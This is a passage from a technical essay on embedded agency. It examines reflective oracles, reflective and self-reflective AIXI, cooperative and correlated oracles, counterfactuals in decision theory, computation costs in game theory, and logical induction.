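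It is less clear that active inference would do away with utility. In *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, Beck states that active inference agents and agents that learn from reward can be mapped onto each other in a standard setting where an agent sees only part of its world. The mapping requires a suitable reward function and a suitable method of updating the agent's beliefs.

This might work as follows. Suppose the animal's model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. The natural logarithms of these are about −0.1 and −2.3, so warmth gets the higher number, as it would from a utility function.

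If the mapping holds, giving up utility functions is partly a change of description. But Beck also says one aim of the approach is to define what the reward function ought to be. The oracle agent model doesn't do this, since its utility function can be any table of numbers.

### How much of the objection the defenders accept

The defender in the 2024 debate accepted two of the three complaints, agreeing that known utilities and computation that uses no resources make the oracle agent a very unrealistic model of human beings. The defender saw these faults as connected, because an agent with such computation could evaluate every state of the world at once and so learn its utilities in a single step. That would require very different laws of physics, and the defender doesn't expect the model to transfer to the real world. Its value is in showing that the paradoxes of mutual prediction have a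 solution, at least for idealised agents.

The defender rejected the complaint about utility as a target, or at least thought it didn't belong on the list. Some programs on ordinary computers do aim at a score. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates many possible sequences of moves and picks the most promising. Being part of the world therefore doesn't stop an agent from aiming at utility. The defender considered it an empirical question whether the first AIs able to automate most work will plan this way or have tendencies that training has reinforced.

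Fallenstein and colleagues had already conceded in 2015 that their agents are unrealistic. They describe the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a first approximation that is easy to analyse and that much of statistics and economics relies on. Real agents differ from it in two ways, because they have limited computing power and because they are part of the world they reason about. The hope in the 2015 paper is that a model with only one of these features will help to show which aspects of real systems come from which. The possible combinations look like this:

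| | Agent outside the world | Agent inside the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited computing** | AIXI | Agent with a reflective oracle |
| **Limited computing** | A chess program, if only its moves matter | Real agents |

The paradox in Matching Pennies remains even when both players have unlimited computing power, so it comes from their being part of the world, not from limited computation. A model that treated the players as part of the world and also limited their computation would make this harder to see.

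The critic therefore disagrees with Fallenstein and colleagues about the method itself, and thinks that starting with an ideal agent and adding realism later has already failed. The method works if the time and energy that thinking takes can be added to a sound theory as a correction, like friction. But the critic counts them as part of what it means to be in the world, since thinking takes time and energy because the agent is a physical thing. Demski and Garrabrant's definition gives the critic some support, because one of its four marks of an embedded agent is being smaller than its environment. On that definition, at least some of the limits that Fallenstein and colleagues set aside as bounded rationality are already part of being inside the world.

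## What the model still supplies from outside the world

Even if thinking used no resources, the oracle agent would not be wholly part of its world. The modeller gives it an oracle that all the other agents share, a program W(a) that specifies what each action would lead to, and complete control over its actions. Researchers have tried to improve on all three, with mixed success.

### Nothing in the agents chooses the equilibrium

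In the coordination game, Ann and Bob each get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. A reflective oracle can make both of them choose action 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. If the probability is 0 or 1, they always match, so each gets 1. If it is 0.5, they match half the time, so each gets 0.5 on average.

The third equilibrium is worse for both players, but neither agent does anything to avoid it. Each makes its one query and follows the answer, and in all three equilibria the answer is a best response to what the other does. When the other player flips a fair coin, both actions are worth 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by changing.

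One could search for an oracle by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving it a little towards the answers that would be right if the agents followed it. Suppose the first guess is that both players choose 1 with probability 0.6. Each player's comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the right answer is always 1, and the search ends with both players choosing 1. If the first guess is 0.4, the search ends with both choosing 0. The outcome depends on the starting guess, which isn't a fact about Ann, Bob or the game.

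The players also need to have the same oracle. Suppose that Ann's oracle makes both players choose 0, and Bob's makes both choose 1. Each oracle is right about players who consult it, but Ann plays up and Bob plays right, so both get a payoff of 0, which is worse than any of the three equilibria. Matching Pennies doesn't have this problem, because every reflective oracle gives both players a probability of one half. Sharing an oracle matters in games with several equilibria, where the players most need help coordinating.

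Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. A culture does solve coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, but through conventions that people learn from each other and whose origins can be explained. The oracle model assumes its convention from the start, and Fallenstein and colleagues even assume that the laws of physics can depend on the same oracle the agent uses. A weaker assumption is enough for a single agent that uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues expect its predictions to converge even if its real surroundings don't depend on an oracle, provided those surroundings are among its hypotheses.

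### Choosing a better oracle

If there are many reflective oracles, we could choose one that is good for the agents who use it. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes this, based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each machine comes with a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its code. A cooperative oracle is roughly a reflective oracle whose answers are Pareto optimal for the machines involved, meaning that no alternative makes one machine better off without making another worse off.

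The difficulty is deciding who counts as involved. *Cooperative Oracles* illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first player's utility is 2*q* − *p* and the second's is 2*p* − *q*, so cooperating lowers a player's own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Neither player will cooperate with a higher probability than the other. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, but they can have any value from 0 to 1. When both equal *p*, each player's utility is *p*, so both would prefer *p* to be 1.

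If we add a third player who has no actions and whose utility is the negative of the other two players' total, raising *p* makes that player worse off, so every value of *p* becomes Pareto optimal. An oracle has to deal with all possible machines, and for each machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, so ordinary Pareto optimality excludes nothing.

To solve this, Garrabrant looks at which machines query the oracle about which others. The two prisoners' programs refer only to each other, so the third player need not affect the oracle's answers about their game. To show that a suitable oracle exists, one can first keep only the reflective oracles that are Pareto optimal for groups of players who depend on nobody outside the group. Among these, one then keeps the oracles that are optimal for the players who depend on those groups, and so on. If there is an infinite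 chain of players, each depending on the next, there may be no first layer, and one has to settle for a limit of such oracles.

Garrabrant left the series unfinished because a co-author was writing it up as a formal paper, and later said he didn't intend to return to it. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* points out that the existing results are about the players' strategies, whereas the usual results on reflective oracles are about the oracle's whole table of answers. It reports a translation of the existence proof from strategies to tables of answers. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium for any number of players and moves. Garrabrant calls his test of who depends on whom clunky, because it looks at which queries a program makes rather than what the program's output depends on.

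In the coordination game, a cooperative oracle would rule out the equilibrium worth 0.5, but it would still have to choose arbitrarily between the other two, which are equally good. It also can't change what the agents want to do. Garrabrant stresses that the oracle must still report accurately what the programs do, and that Pareto optimality is only used to choose between answers that are already consistent. The prisoners in his example cooperate because their programs match each other's probability of cooperating. If their programs always defected, the only consistent answer would be that they defect. A cooperative oracle makes a better choice for the agents, but the modeller still has to supply the oracle.

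### Oracles whose answers are correlated

*A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* takes a different approach. The set of ordinary reflective oracles has gaps. For example, the self-fulfilling machine, which outputs the oracle's answer about itself, can output 1 only with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. A small change in an agent's code can therefore force the oracle to jump from one solution to another, which makes decision problems hard to analyse.

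Like the oracle proposed at the 2015 workshop, the correlated oracle draws all its answers jointly at random. But each answer must now be correct given that the oracle gave it. The oracle may give Ann the answer "up" only if that is her best action given what Bob is likely to do when she gets that answer. When the machines represent players in a game, these oracles correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

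The condition rules out the workshop's outcome for Matching Pennies, in which both players choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half. Under the new condition, the second player would learn from the answer "heads" that the first was also playing heads, and would do better to play tails. In the coordination game, by contrast, the oracle can select up-left or down-right with equal probability. Ann and Bob then always match and each get 1, although neither choice can be predicted.

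The post proves that such an oracle exists and that the set of them is convex, so any mixture of two correlated oracles is another and the gaps disappear. It also conjectures that a program could find approximate versions quickly, as it can for approximate correlated equilibria. But the proofs only cover a finite list of machines that provably halt, and a machine's query may not depend on the oracle's answer to that machine. This rule allows two players to ask about each other but excludes the liar machine.

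Selection also becomes harder in one respect, because the correlated oracles for the coordination game include all three original equilibria and every mixture of them. There are now infinitely many outcomes to choose from.

### What would follow from an action not taken

To compare two actions, the agent needs to know what each would lead to, but it will take only one of them. The modeller therefore writes a program, W(a), that specifies what would follow from each action a. What to write is fairly clear for a bet on a coin, because the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, but it is harder to decide when the world contains a copy of the agent.

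Take the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier and divide them by three, so that they fit the range from 0 to 1:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1/3 |

Let action 1 be defecting, and let *c* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Under causal decision theory, W(*a*) replaces the agent's output with *a* and runs the copy's code unchanged. Defecting is then worth *c* + (1 − *c*)/3 and cooperating is worth 2*c*/3, so defecting is worth 1/3 more whatever *c* is. The comparison machine E therefore outputs 1, for "defect", with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above one half, so a reflective oracle always answers 1 and the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1/3, though both would have got 2/3 if both had cooperated.

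A causal theorist would say that the agent chose correctly, because its output has no influence on the copy's. If the copy defects, defecting gets the agent 1/3 instead of 0, and if the copy cooperates, defecting gets it 1 instead of 2/3. Two cooperators do get higher payoffs than two defectors, but on this view each was lucky to face a cooperator, and either one would have gotten even more by defecting.

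The evidential reply is that the agent is comparing outcomes that can't all happen. If a program reliably gives the same output, two runs of it will never end with one cooperating and the other defecting, so the real choice is between 2/3 and 1/3. Meulemans and colleagues argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent that sees itself as part of the world should count its own deliberation as evidence about similar agents. Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as organisms that share genes do, or because they arrived at the same solution separately. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices at different times.

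The evidential reply seems strong when the other player is an exact copy. It weakens quickly as the players become less alike, because an agent that is less than 75% sure the other will make the same choice should defect under either theory.

The oracle can't settle the dispute, because the modeller has already settled it by writing W(a). If the modeller instead writes a W(a) that replaces both outputs with a, defecting is worth 1/3 and cooperating 2/3, so E outputs 1 with probability (1/3 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle then always answers 0, and the agent cooperates. The rest of the agent's code is unchanged, and the theorem that it maximises expected utility still holds, relative to the new W(a).

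Fallenstein and colleagues require W(a) to agree with the real world when a is the action the agent really takes. Both versions pass this test. In the first, both players defect, and W(1) correctly describes two defectors. In the second, both cooperate, and W(0) correctly describes two cooperators. The versions disagree only about what would have happened otherwise, and nothing that happens in either world shows which is right. (The second version does fail if the agent randomises. The oracle answers the two copies independently, so they can end up with different actions.)

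An evidential agent might need less supplied from outside, because it could learn from experience how its actions correlate with events in the world. But if it were certain that it would defect, it would have to divide by zero to evaluate cooperating, like the agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills. The same problem also arises when an agent tries to predict its own behaviour.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

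W(a) also assumes that the action the agent chooses is the action that takes place. For an agent that plans several moves ahead, this includes all the later moves in the plan. AIXI makes the same assumption: it treats its actions as inputs to the world, so it predicts its observations but not its actions.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. High radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose that staying outside a room is worth 0.5, going in and working properly is worth 1, and going in and breaking something is worth 0. If radiation makes the robot break something 80% of the time, going in is worth only 0.2 on average. An AIXI robot would keep going in, because each time it would plan to work properly once inside and would value that plan at 1.

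Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, treats its actions and observations as one sequence and predicts both. At each step, for every action it could take, it calculates the total reward it expects given its history and that action, with later rewards counting for less. It predicts its later actions in the same way as everything else, rather than planning them. After some experience with irradiated rooms, it predicts that going in will lead to broken equipment, so it stays outside.

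Wyeth had tried to predict the whole sequence years earlier, without an oracle. The problem was that AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI, so nothing guarantees that it will learn to predict its own actions. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle, so the usual results on Bayesian learning apply to the agent's predictions of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently proposes joint prediction and also examines Wyeth's agent.

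*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related agent, Self-AIXI. It also predicts its own actions instead of planning them, but it keeps its beliefs about its own strategy separate from its beliefs about its surroundings. Wyeth shows that when both sets of beliefs cover everything an oracle machine can compute, the separation makes little difference, because the separate beliefs and the joint ones each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. So an agent can learn whether it is separate from the world, whichever assumption it starts with.

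### How it handles corrupted actions

Wyeth represents the radiation as a function that takes the agent's chosen action and the history so far, and returns the action that actually takes place. If an oracle machine can compute this function, the agent's strategy and its surroundings, the agent learns to predict correctly in the situations its own behaviour leads to. To learn the value of other actions, it needs to see them tried, so Wyeth also assumes that the radiation always gives every action at least some fixed chance of happening. The agent then eventually chooses actions that are close to the best available. Wyeth admits that this assumption builds in exploration that the agent doesn't have to choose.

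The agent doesn't correct for every kind of interference. If something always swaps left and right, an agent that wants to go left should choose right. Self-reflective AIXI chooses left, because it calculates which action would be best if it took place, not which command would produce that action. An earlier agent by Wyeth and Hutter does correct for the swap, by recomputing at every step what its past actions really were. Wyeth defends the newer agent on the grounds that a decision theory should tell us which action we want to take when we have control. That is reasonable as an account of choice, but a robot with its left and right motors swapped would still drive in the wrong direction.

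### Sink or swim

Self-prediction can also make an agent too cautious. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to cross from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. Staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0.

An agent that plans ahead plans to jump and then swim, which is worth 1. An agent that predicts its later actions has to estimate how likely it is to swim once it is in the water. If it thinks the probability is 0.4, jumping is worth 0.4 and it stays where it is. It never learns that it would in fact swim if it jumped, since at that point swimming would be worth 1 and sinking 0.

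The agent on the island and the robot outside the irradiated room both decline a good plan because they don't expect to carry it out. The robot is right about this, but the agent on the island is mistaken and could find that out only by jumping. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable, because an agent built to trust its future self couldn't take the radiation into account.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but they relied on two assumptions. The first was that the agent's own strategy is among those it considers possible. They gave no set of strategies for which this is true, though Wyeth and colleagues later used a reflective oracle to construct one. The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "reasonable off-policy", concerns what the agent believes about actions it wouldn't take. In the swimmer's case, the agent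 would have to know that it would swim without ever having jumped. Wyeth considers this assumption inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

Wyeth tried to replace the second assumption with a more transparent condition, self-trust. Wyeth's theorem was that an agent in a deterministic world will behave nearly optimally if it is confident enough in the true account of the world and of its own decision rule. A note added to the post marks the theorem as broken, and Wyeth doesn't think it is true as stated. One step in the proof wrongly assumes that the agent's estimates are nearly right even for actions it would never take.

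Suppose the swimmer is 99% confident in a correct description of itself, in which it stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water. It gives the other 1% to a description in which it jumps and sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. The correct description gives jumping a probability of zero, so it drops out of the calculation, leaving only the description in which the agent drowns. The agent therefore stays on the island, as the correct description predicts. No degree of confidence short of certainty helps, and with complete certainty the agent would be dividing by zero.

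Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI never divides by zero, because it assigns every finite history a positive probability. He says it is an open problem what happens when learning pushes an action's probability very close to zero. The example suggests that the answer may depend on which unlikely hypotheses remain.

According to the note on the theorem, cooperative oracles might repair it. Wyeth has continued to publish on AIXI, but no title on his list of posts up to August 2026 mentions a repair. The closest result is in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by Kim and Lee (2026). They change Self-AIXI so that it occasionally takes a random action, and prove that its behaviour then becomes nearly optimal in the long run. They describe the assumptions of Catt and colleagues as unjustified, and their own proof doesn't need the condition on untried actions.

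Random actions would eventually get the swimmer off the island, and it would probably learn that it can swim. But Kim and Lee's result is about Self-AIXI, so it doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem. The designer also adds the exploration from outside. An agent that acts at random will sometimes jump in where it really would drown, without having calculated that the experiment is worth the risk.

### Whether an embedded agent must have limited resources

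All these agents have unlimited computing power, and some researchers would say that this alone disqualifies them as embedded agents. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) wanted to measure the intelligence of fully embedded agents, meaning agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits the time and space they have to compute. Demski and Garrabrant likewise treat being smaller than the world as part of being embedded.

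Wyeth, like Fallenstein and colleagues, keeps the two ideas separate and asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. He concedes that this may not be a well-defined question. If the universe has limited computing power, so does everything in it, and the result might be a "theory of nothing". One could instead study agents with more and more computing power and see what their behaviour approaches, but that might depend on how fast the agent's power grows relative to that of its surroundings.

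One reason for the separation is that some problems of being inside the world don't seem to come from limited resources. Radiation can corrupt a robot's actions however fast the robot thinks, and a copy of an agent raises the same question about W(a) however powerful the two are. Someone who insists that embedded agents have limited resources can still accept these results, but would say they cover only part of embedding.

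The two sides also want different things from a theory of rationality. In an online discussion of embedded agency, one participant argued that such theories usually get their content from being defined a level above the agents they are used to judge. AIXI, for example, can serve as a standard for computable agents because it isn't computable itself. An agent that is part of the world has no higher level to appeal to, so on this view a theory of embedded agents would have to be very different.

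A defender of reflective oracles replied that they remove the need for a higher level, since reflective AIXIs converge to a Nash equilibrium against each other. The defender granted that this has little bearing on our world, but thought limited resources were the only difference between our world and that setting. The first participant hadn't known of these results and accepted that they were relevant, but said the two were using "embeddedness" differently. One suggestion was that a theory of embedded rationality might apply to agents as powerful as the theory's own ideal agent, or to agents of any power. Reflective AIXI provides the first kind of theory. It can explain why a reflective AIXI is well designed for a world that contains its equals, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular robot is well designed for our world.

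## Whether free computation is a harmless simplification

The objection that computation costs nothing is about two assumptions: that agents can compute without limit, and that computing is free and has no side effects. The oracle agent model makes both, but they don't have to go together. A student with a pocket calculator and a spare afternoon can only compute so much but pays nothing for it, while a company that rents a data centre can compute far more but pays for every hour.

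### Successive guesses with no stopping rule

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a given query. Then we could build a machine T that computes this probability for the query (T, 0.5) to within 1/3, outputs 0 if the result is above 0.5, and outputs 1 otherwise. T computes the probability itself instead of calling the oracle, so its output is deterministic, and the oracle must give the same answer to the query every time. If that answer is 1, T's result is at least 2/3, so T outputs 0 and the oracle is wrong. If the answer is 0, T's result is at most 1/3, so T outputs 1 and the oracle is again wrong.

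Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can make successive guesses that converge to the oracle's values, but there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is a simple example. To guess whether a program halts, one can run it, answer "no" while it is running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But a "no" after a billion steps could still be wrong, because the program may halt later.

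The program that searches for an oracle lists all possible queries, then works in stages. At stage *k* it has a guess for each of the first *k* queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It tests these guesses by running the machines in the queries for *k* steps each. When a machine consults the oracle, the program uses the guessed probability, with a small allowance for rounding. A machine that runs out of steps or makes a query beyond the first *k* counts as having no output. The guesses pass if they don't yet break the oracle's conditions, and the program then moves on to stage *k* + 1, where each old guess may shift by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no set of guesses passes there, the program goes back and tries different earlier guesses.

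Suppose the liar machine's query is among the first three and the machine needs five steps to finish. At stage 3 the machine has no output, so the program may guess that the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.25. That guess can rise to at most 0.3125 at stage 4 and 0.34375 at stage 5. But the machine finishes at stage 5, where only a guess of 0.5 passes, so the program has to return to stage 3 or earlier and start from a different guess.

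Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of guesses, so the program returns to it only finitely often. Some path never fails, because a reflective oracle exists. The guesses therefore eventually settle. But guesses that have passed every test so far can still fail when a slow machine halts. No program can calculate how long to wait before trusting them. If one could, running the search for that long would compute the oracle, which the machine T rules out.

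Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to machines with any finite set of outputs and to the stricter definition with a single cutoff. Their search also rejects guesses if the cutoffs for the different outputs can no longer add up to 1. They point out that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, since some let programs compute distributions that no program without an oracle can approach in the limit.

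*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts limit-computability as a major advantage of reflective AIXI, because it provides an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. Nobody has shown that ordinary AIXI is limit-computable if it must choose exactly the best action. Kusum notes that ordinary Solomonoff induction's predictions are also, in general, only limit-computable. So a predictor that can model others as powerful as itself need not be harder to approximate than one that can't.

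That is an achievement, but the search would be much more useful as an anytime algorithm if its answers improved steadily. The answer after an hour may be worse than after a minute. Stopping early is especially risky for two players. Suppose Ann and Bob both run the search to play the coordination game, and Ann stops first. If an unrelated query then fails its test, Bob's search may go back and replace up-left with down-right before he stops it. Ann plays up, Bob plays right, and both get nothing.

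Hutter defined a computable version of ordinary AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each may run. The abstract of the 2015 paper on reflective AIXI describes no such version. A simple time limit would bring back the original difficulty, because two agents with equal limits can't each simulate the other to the end. Unlimited computation also removes any reason for an agent to rewrite itself to think faster. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* still calls unlimited computation the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

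### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A program can approximate reflective answers to any chosen accuracy for the finite lists of queries that Fallenstein and colleagues turn into games. But finding reflective answers is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, because the players in a game are in equilibrium exactly when the answers to their queries are reflective.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can exist without there being a fast way to find it. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical PPAD problem resembles a huge city of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street in and at most one street out. You start at a junction with a street out and none in. If you keep driving, you can never return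 to a junction you have passed, so your route must end somewhere. The task is to find a junction where some route ends, or where another one begins. You have no map, only a small program that lists the streets at any junction. If the junctions have names of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ of them, and your route may pass through most.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two-player games. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore also solve the street problem and everything else in PPAD. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The more familiar notion of NP-completeness doesn't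 fit here because it concerns problems that ask whether a solution exists.

For three or more players, the theorem is about approximate equilibria, because exact ones may involve irrational numbers. For example, the machine that makes the query (M, 0.5) twice is represented by a five-player game whose equilibrium includes the square root of one half.

PPAD-completeness is also a claim about the worst case. Linear programming quickly solves Matching Pennies and any other two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It also finds a correlated equilibrium of any game whose payoffs one can write out in a table. This gives some support to the hope that correlated oracles will be easier to approximate than ordinary ones.

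Answering the agent's single query can therefore require an enormous amount of computation, even in a finite game. The computer scientist Kamal Jain applied this point to economics, arguing that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. Free computation may still be a harmless simplification for real markets if their equilibria are easy to find, but that has to be shown case by case. The oracle model can't help show it, because its agents reach every equilibrium in the same single step.

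### When randomising has a price

Using computation might lower a player's payoff even if the player has unlimited computing power. Suppose that in Matching Pennies a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and any player who randomises loses 0.05. If the opponent flips a fair coin, flipping one too is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, but always playing heads, or always tails, is worth 0.5. The usual equilibrium, in which both players flip fair coins, is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

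No other equilibrium takes its place. Whatever the opponent does, one of the two fixed actions is worth at least as much as any mixture before the charge is subtracted, and more afterwards, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed actions, the loser can win by switching. The size of the charge doesn't matter, so even a millionth would eliminate the equilibrium.

Even a tiny charge removes the exact equilibrium, but the players can still be close to one. If both flip fair coins, neither can gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy, and with a charge of a millionth, neither can gain more than a millionth.

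Halpern and Pass study games like this in general. Each player chooses a program instead of an action, and the player's utility depends on both the outcome and the resources the program uses. In their rock, paper, scissors example, randomising uses more resources than playing a fixed action, which lowers the player's utility. The game has no equilibrium, for the same reason as Matching Pennies.

The best fixed action isn't always the one that beats the opponent's most likely move. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock 46% of the time, scissors 44% and paper 10%. Paper beats rock but earns only 0.46 − 0.44 = 0.02 on average, because it loses to scissors. Rock earns 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. The example still has no equilibrium, but proving this requires comparing all three actions.

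Deducting from players' payoffs for computation can also create an equilibrium. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 50 times, with the same payoffs as in the grim-trigger example, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If computation is free, both should defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Pass observe that a deduction for using memory can change this. Against Tit for Tat, defecting in round 50 gains 1, which after discounting is worth only about 0.006 at the start. If keeping count of the rounds reduces a player's payoff by 0.01, the player does better not to count, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use Tit for Tat.

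The oracle agent can't make this kind of trade-off. If each query subtracted 0.05 from its payoff, both of its actions would be worth 0.05 less, so the difference between them, and therefore its choice, would stay the same. The world program can't include a penalty for randomising, because no oracle machine can reliably test whether an agent's probability of acting is exactly 0 or 1. The agent could respond to a penalty for thinking only if it could choose between ways of thinking. One could treat those as its actions, but choosing among them would also take thought, which would be penalised too.

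If computation reduces payoffs, players will sometimes accept a lower but safer payoff instead of trying to outguess each other, but this doesn't always resolve the paradox of mutual prediction. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a player can guess whether a long number is prime or take a small certain payment. The player should take the payment if checking the number reduces their payoff enough. In Matching Pennies, the safe choice is to flip a coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.45 whatever the opponent does. But a player who expects the opponent to choose safety would rather avoid the 0.05 deduction for flipping the coin, so safety isn't a stable outcome there.

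### The Heating Up game

Computing can also change the world in ways unrelated to a fee. Nate Soares, a co-author of the reflective AIXI paper, illustrates this with the Heating Up game, which Wyeth quotes. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or try to crack the box open and take them all. To crack it, the agent must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but takes an enormous amount of computation to undo. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes.

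Soares argues that AIXI can't understand why a sensible agent with ordinary hardware takes one prize, because AIXI doesn't see itself as something that runs on hardware. It can never consider that thinking for longer will make it hotter.

Wyeth thinks the example is poor. A real program could only approximate AIXI, and if it controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn which ones are followed by heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair to it, though with enough experience of similar situations it will still predict the heat. Which case applies depends on how much of the machine one counts as the agent.

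Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose, as radiation does to the robot at the disaster site. Self-reflective AIXI is meant to handle this problem.

Wyeth's reply seems right about programs that approximate AIXI, but it doesn't help with an ideal agent whose thinking gives off no heat. An agent with a reflective oracle could describe a machine that tries every possible input until it finds one that matches the hash, then outputs the first digit of that input. A query about this machine gives the first digit, and one query about a similar machine gives each later digit, so 256 queries are enough for a 256-bit input. The agent never runs the search, so it stays cool and is right to take all ten prizes, but recommending the same choice to a robot would be disastrous.

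An agent with unlimited computing power also has no reason to use a calculator or write down an intermediate result. Wyeth calls this the "scratchpad problem" and credits it to Demski. Wyeth tried to avoid it by having AIXI send a few bits of advice to a more limited reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's computing power leaves little of interest to study in such a design. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing, though approximations to AIXI might.

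### Theories without logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows the definition of π, for example, it also knows the billionth digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) drops the assumption that agents are logically omniscient and describes a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out.

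Garrabrant and colleagues' method is a kind of market. Every day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each claim, and a share in a claim pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices serve as probabilities. The traders are all the strategies that a program can carry out efficiently, and the prices must prevent any of them from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the price of "this distant digit is a 7" should settle near 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market.

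The market handles self-reference in nearly the same way as a reflective oracle. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 0.5". If the price is well below 0.5, the claim is true and traders can profit by buying, and if it is well above, the claim is false and they can profit by selling. Over time, the prices of claims like this converge to 0.5. Each trader's orders must change gradually with the price, so no trader can behave one way at exactly 0.5 and very differently just below it. This condition allows a fixed-point theorem to be used to find the day's prices. The proof that a reflective oracle exists relies in the same way on an oracle machine's inability to test for exact equality.

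Logical induction is a theory of belief, so it doesn't by itself recover the result that agents play Nash equilibria. An agent that uses the market's prices to choose also needs to know what would follow from actions it won't take, which is the same problem as with the $5 and $10 bills. There is reason to expect a weaker result in repeated games. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that if players choose best replies to well-calibrated forecasts, their average play approaches the correlated equilibria. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the market's prices become well calibrated in a similar sense. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the program that runs the market is far too slow to use.

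Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer start from choices instead of beliefs in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts the reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and over time these estimates must not be too high on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of the predictions. The agent only has to compare predicted rewards with actual ones, which takes little more computation than running the hypotheses. It never has to work out everything that follows from an action.

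Suppose two such agents currently cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and expect 2 each. One hypothesis is that an agent will get 3 by defecting. The agent has to test this infinitely often, but the tests can become rarer and rarer. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, each test yields only 1 and the hypothesis fails, so the agents can go on cooperating in almost every round. If the other agent cooperates during the tests, the agent gets the predicted 3 and cooperation breaks down.

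Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that agents of this kind can settle into any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. This includes many outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria of the single-round game, such as mutual cooperation. The theory thus accounts for agents that face equally capable opponents without an oracle, but it narrows down their behavior much less than a reflective oracle does, which limits the outcome to the game's Nash equilibria.

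In both theories, agents have limited computing power but lose no utility by using it, so nothing in either theory would stop them from cracking Soares's box. Halpern and Pass do subtract utility for computation, but they assume that each player somehow ends up with the best program and loses no utility in finding it.

### How far the idealisation can be trusted

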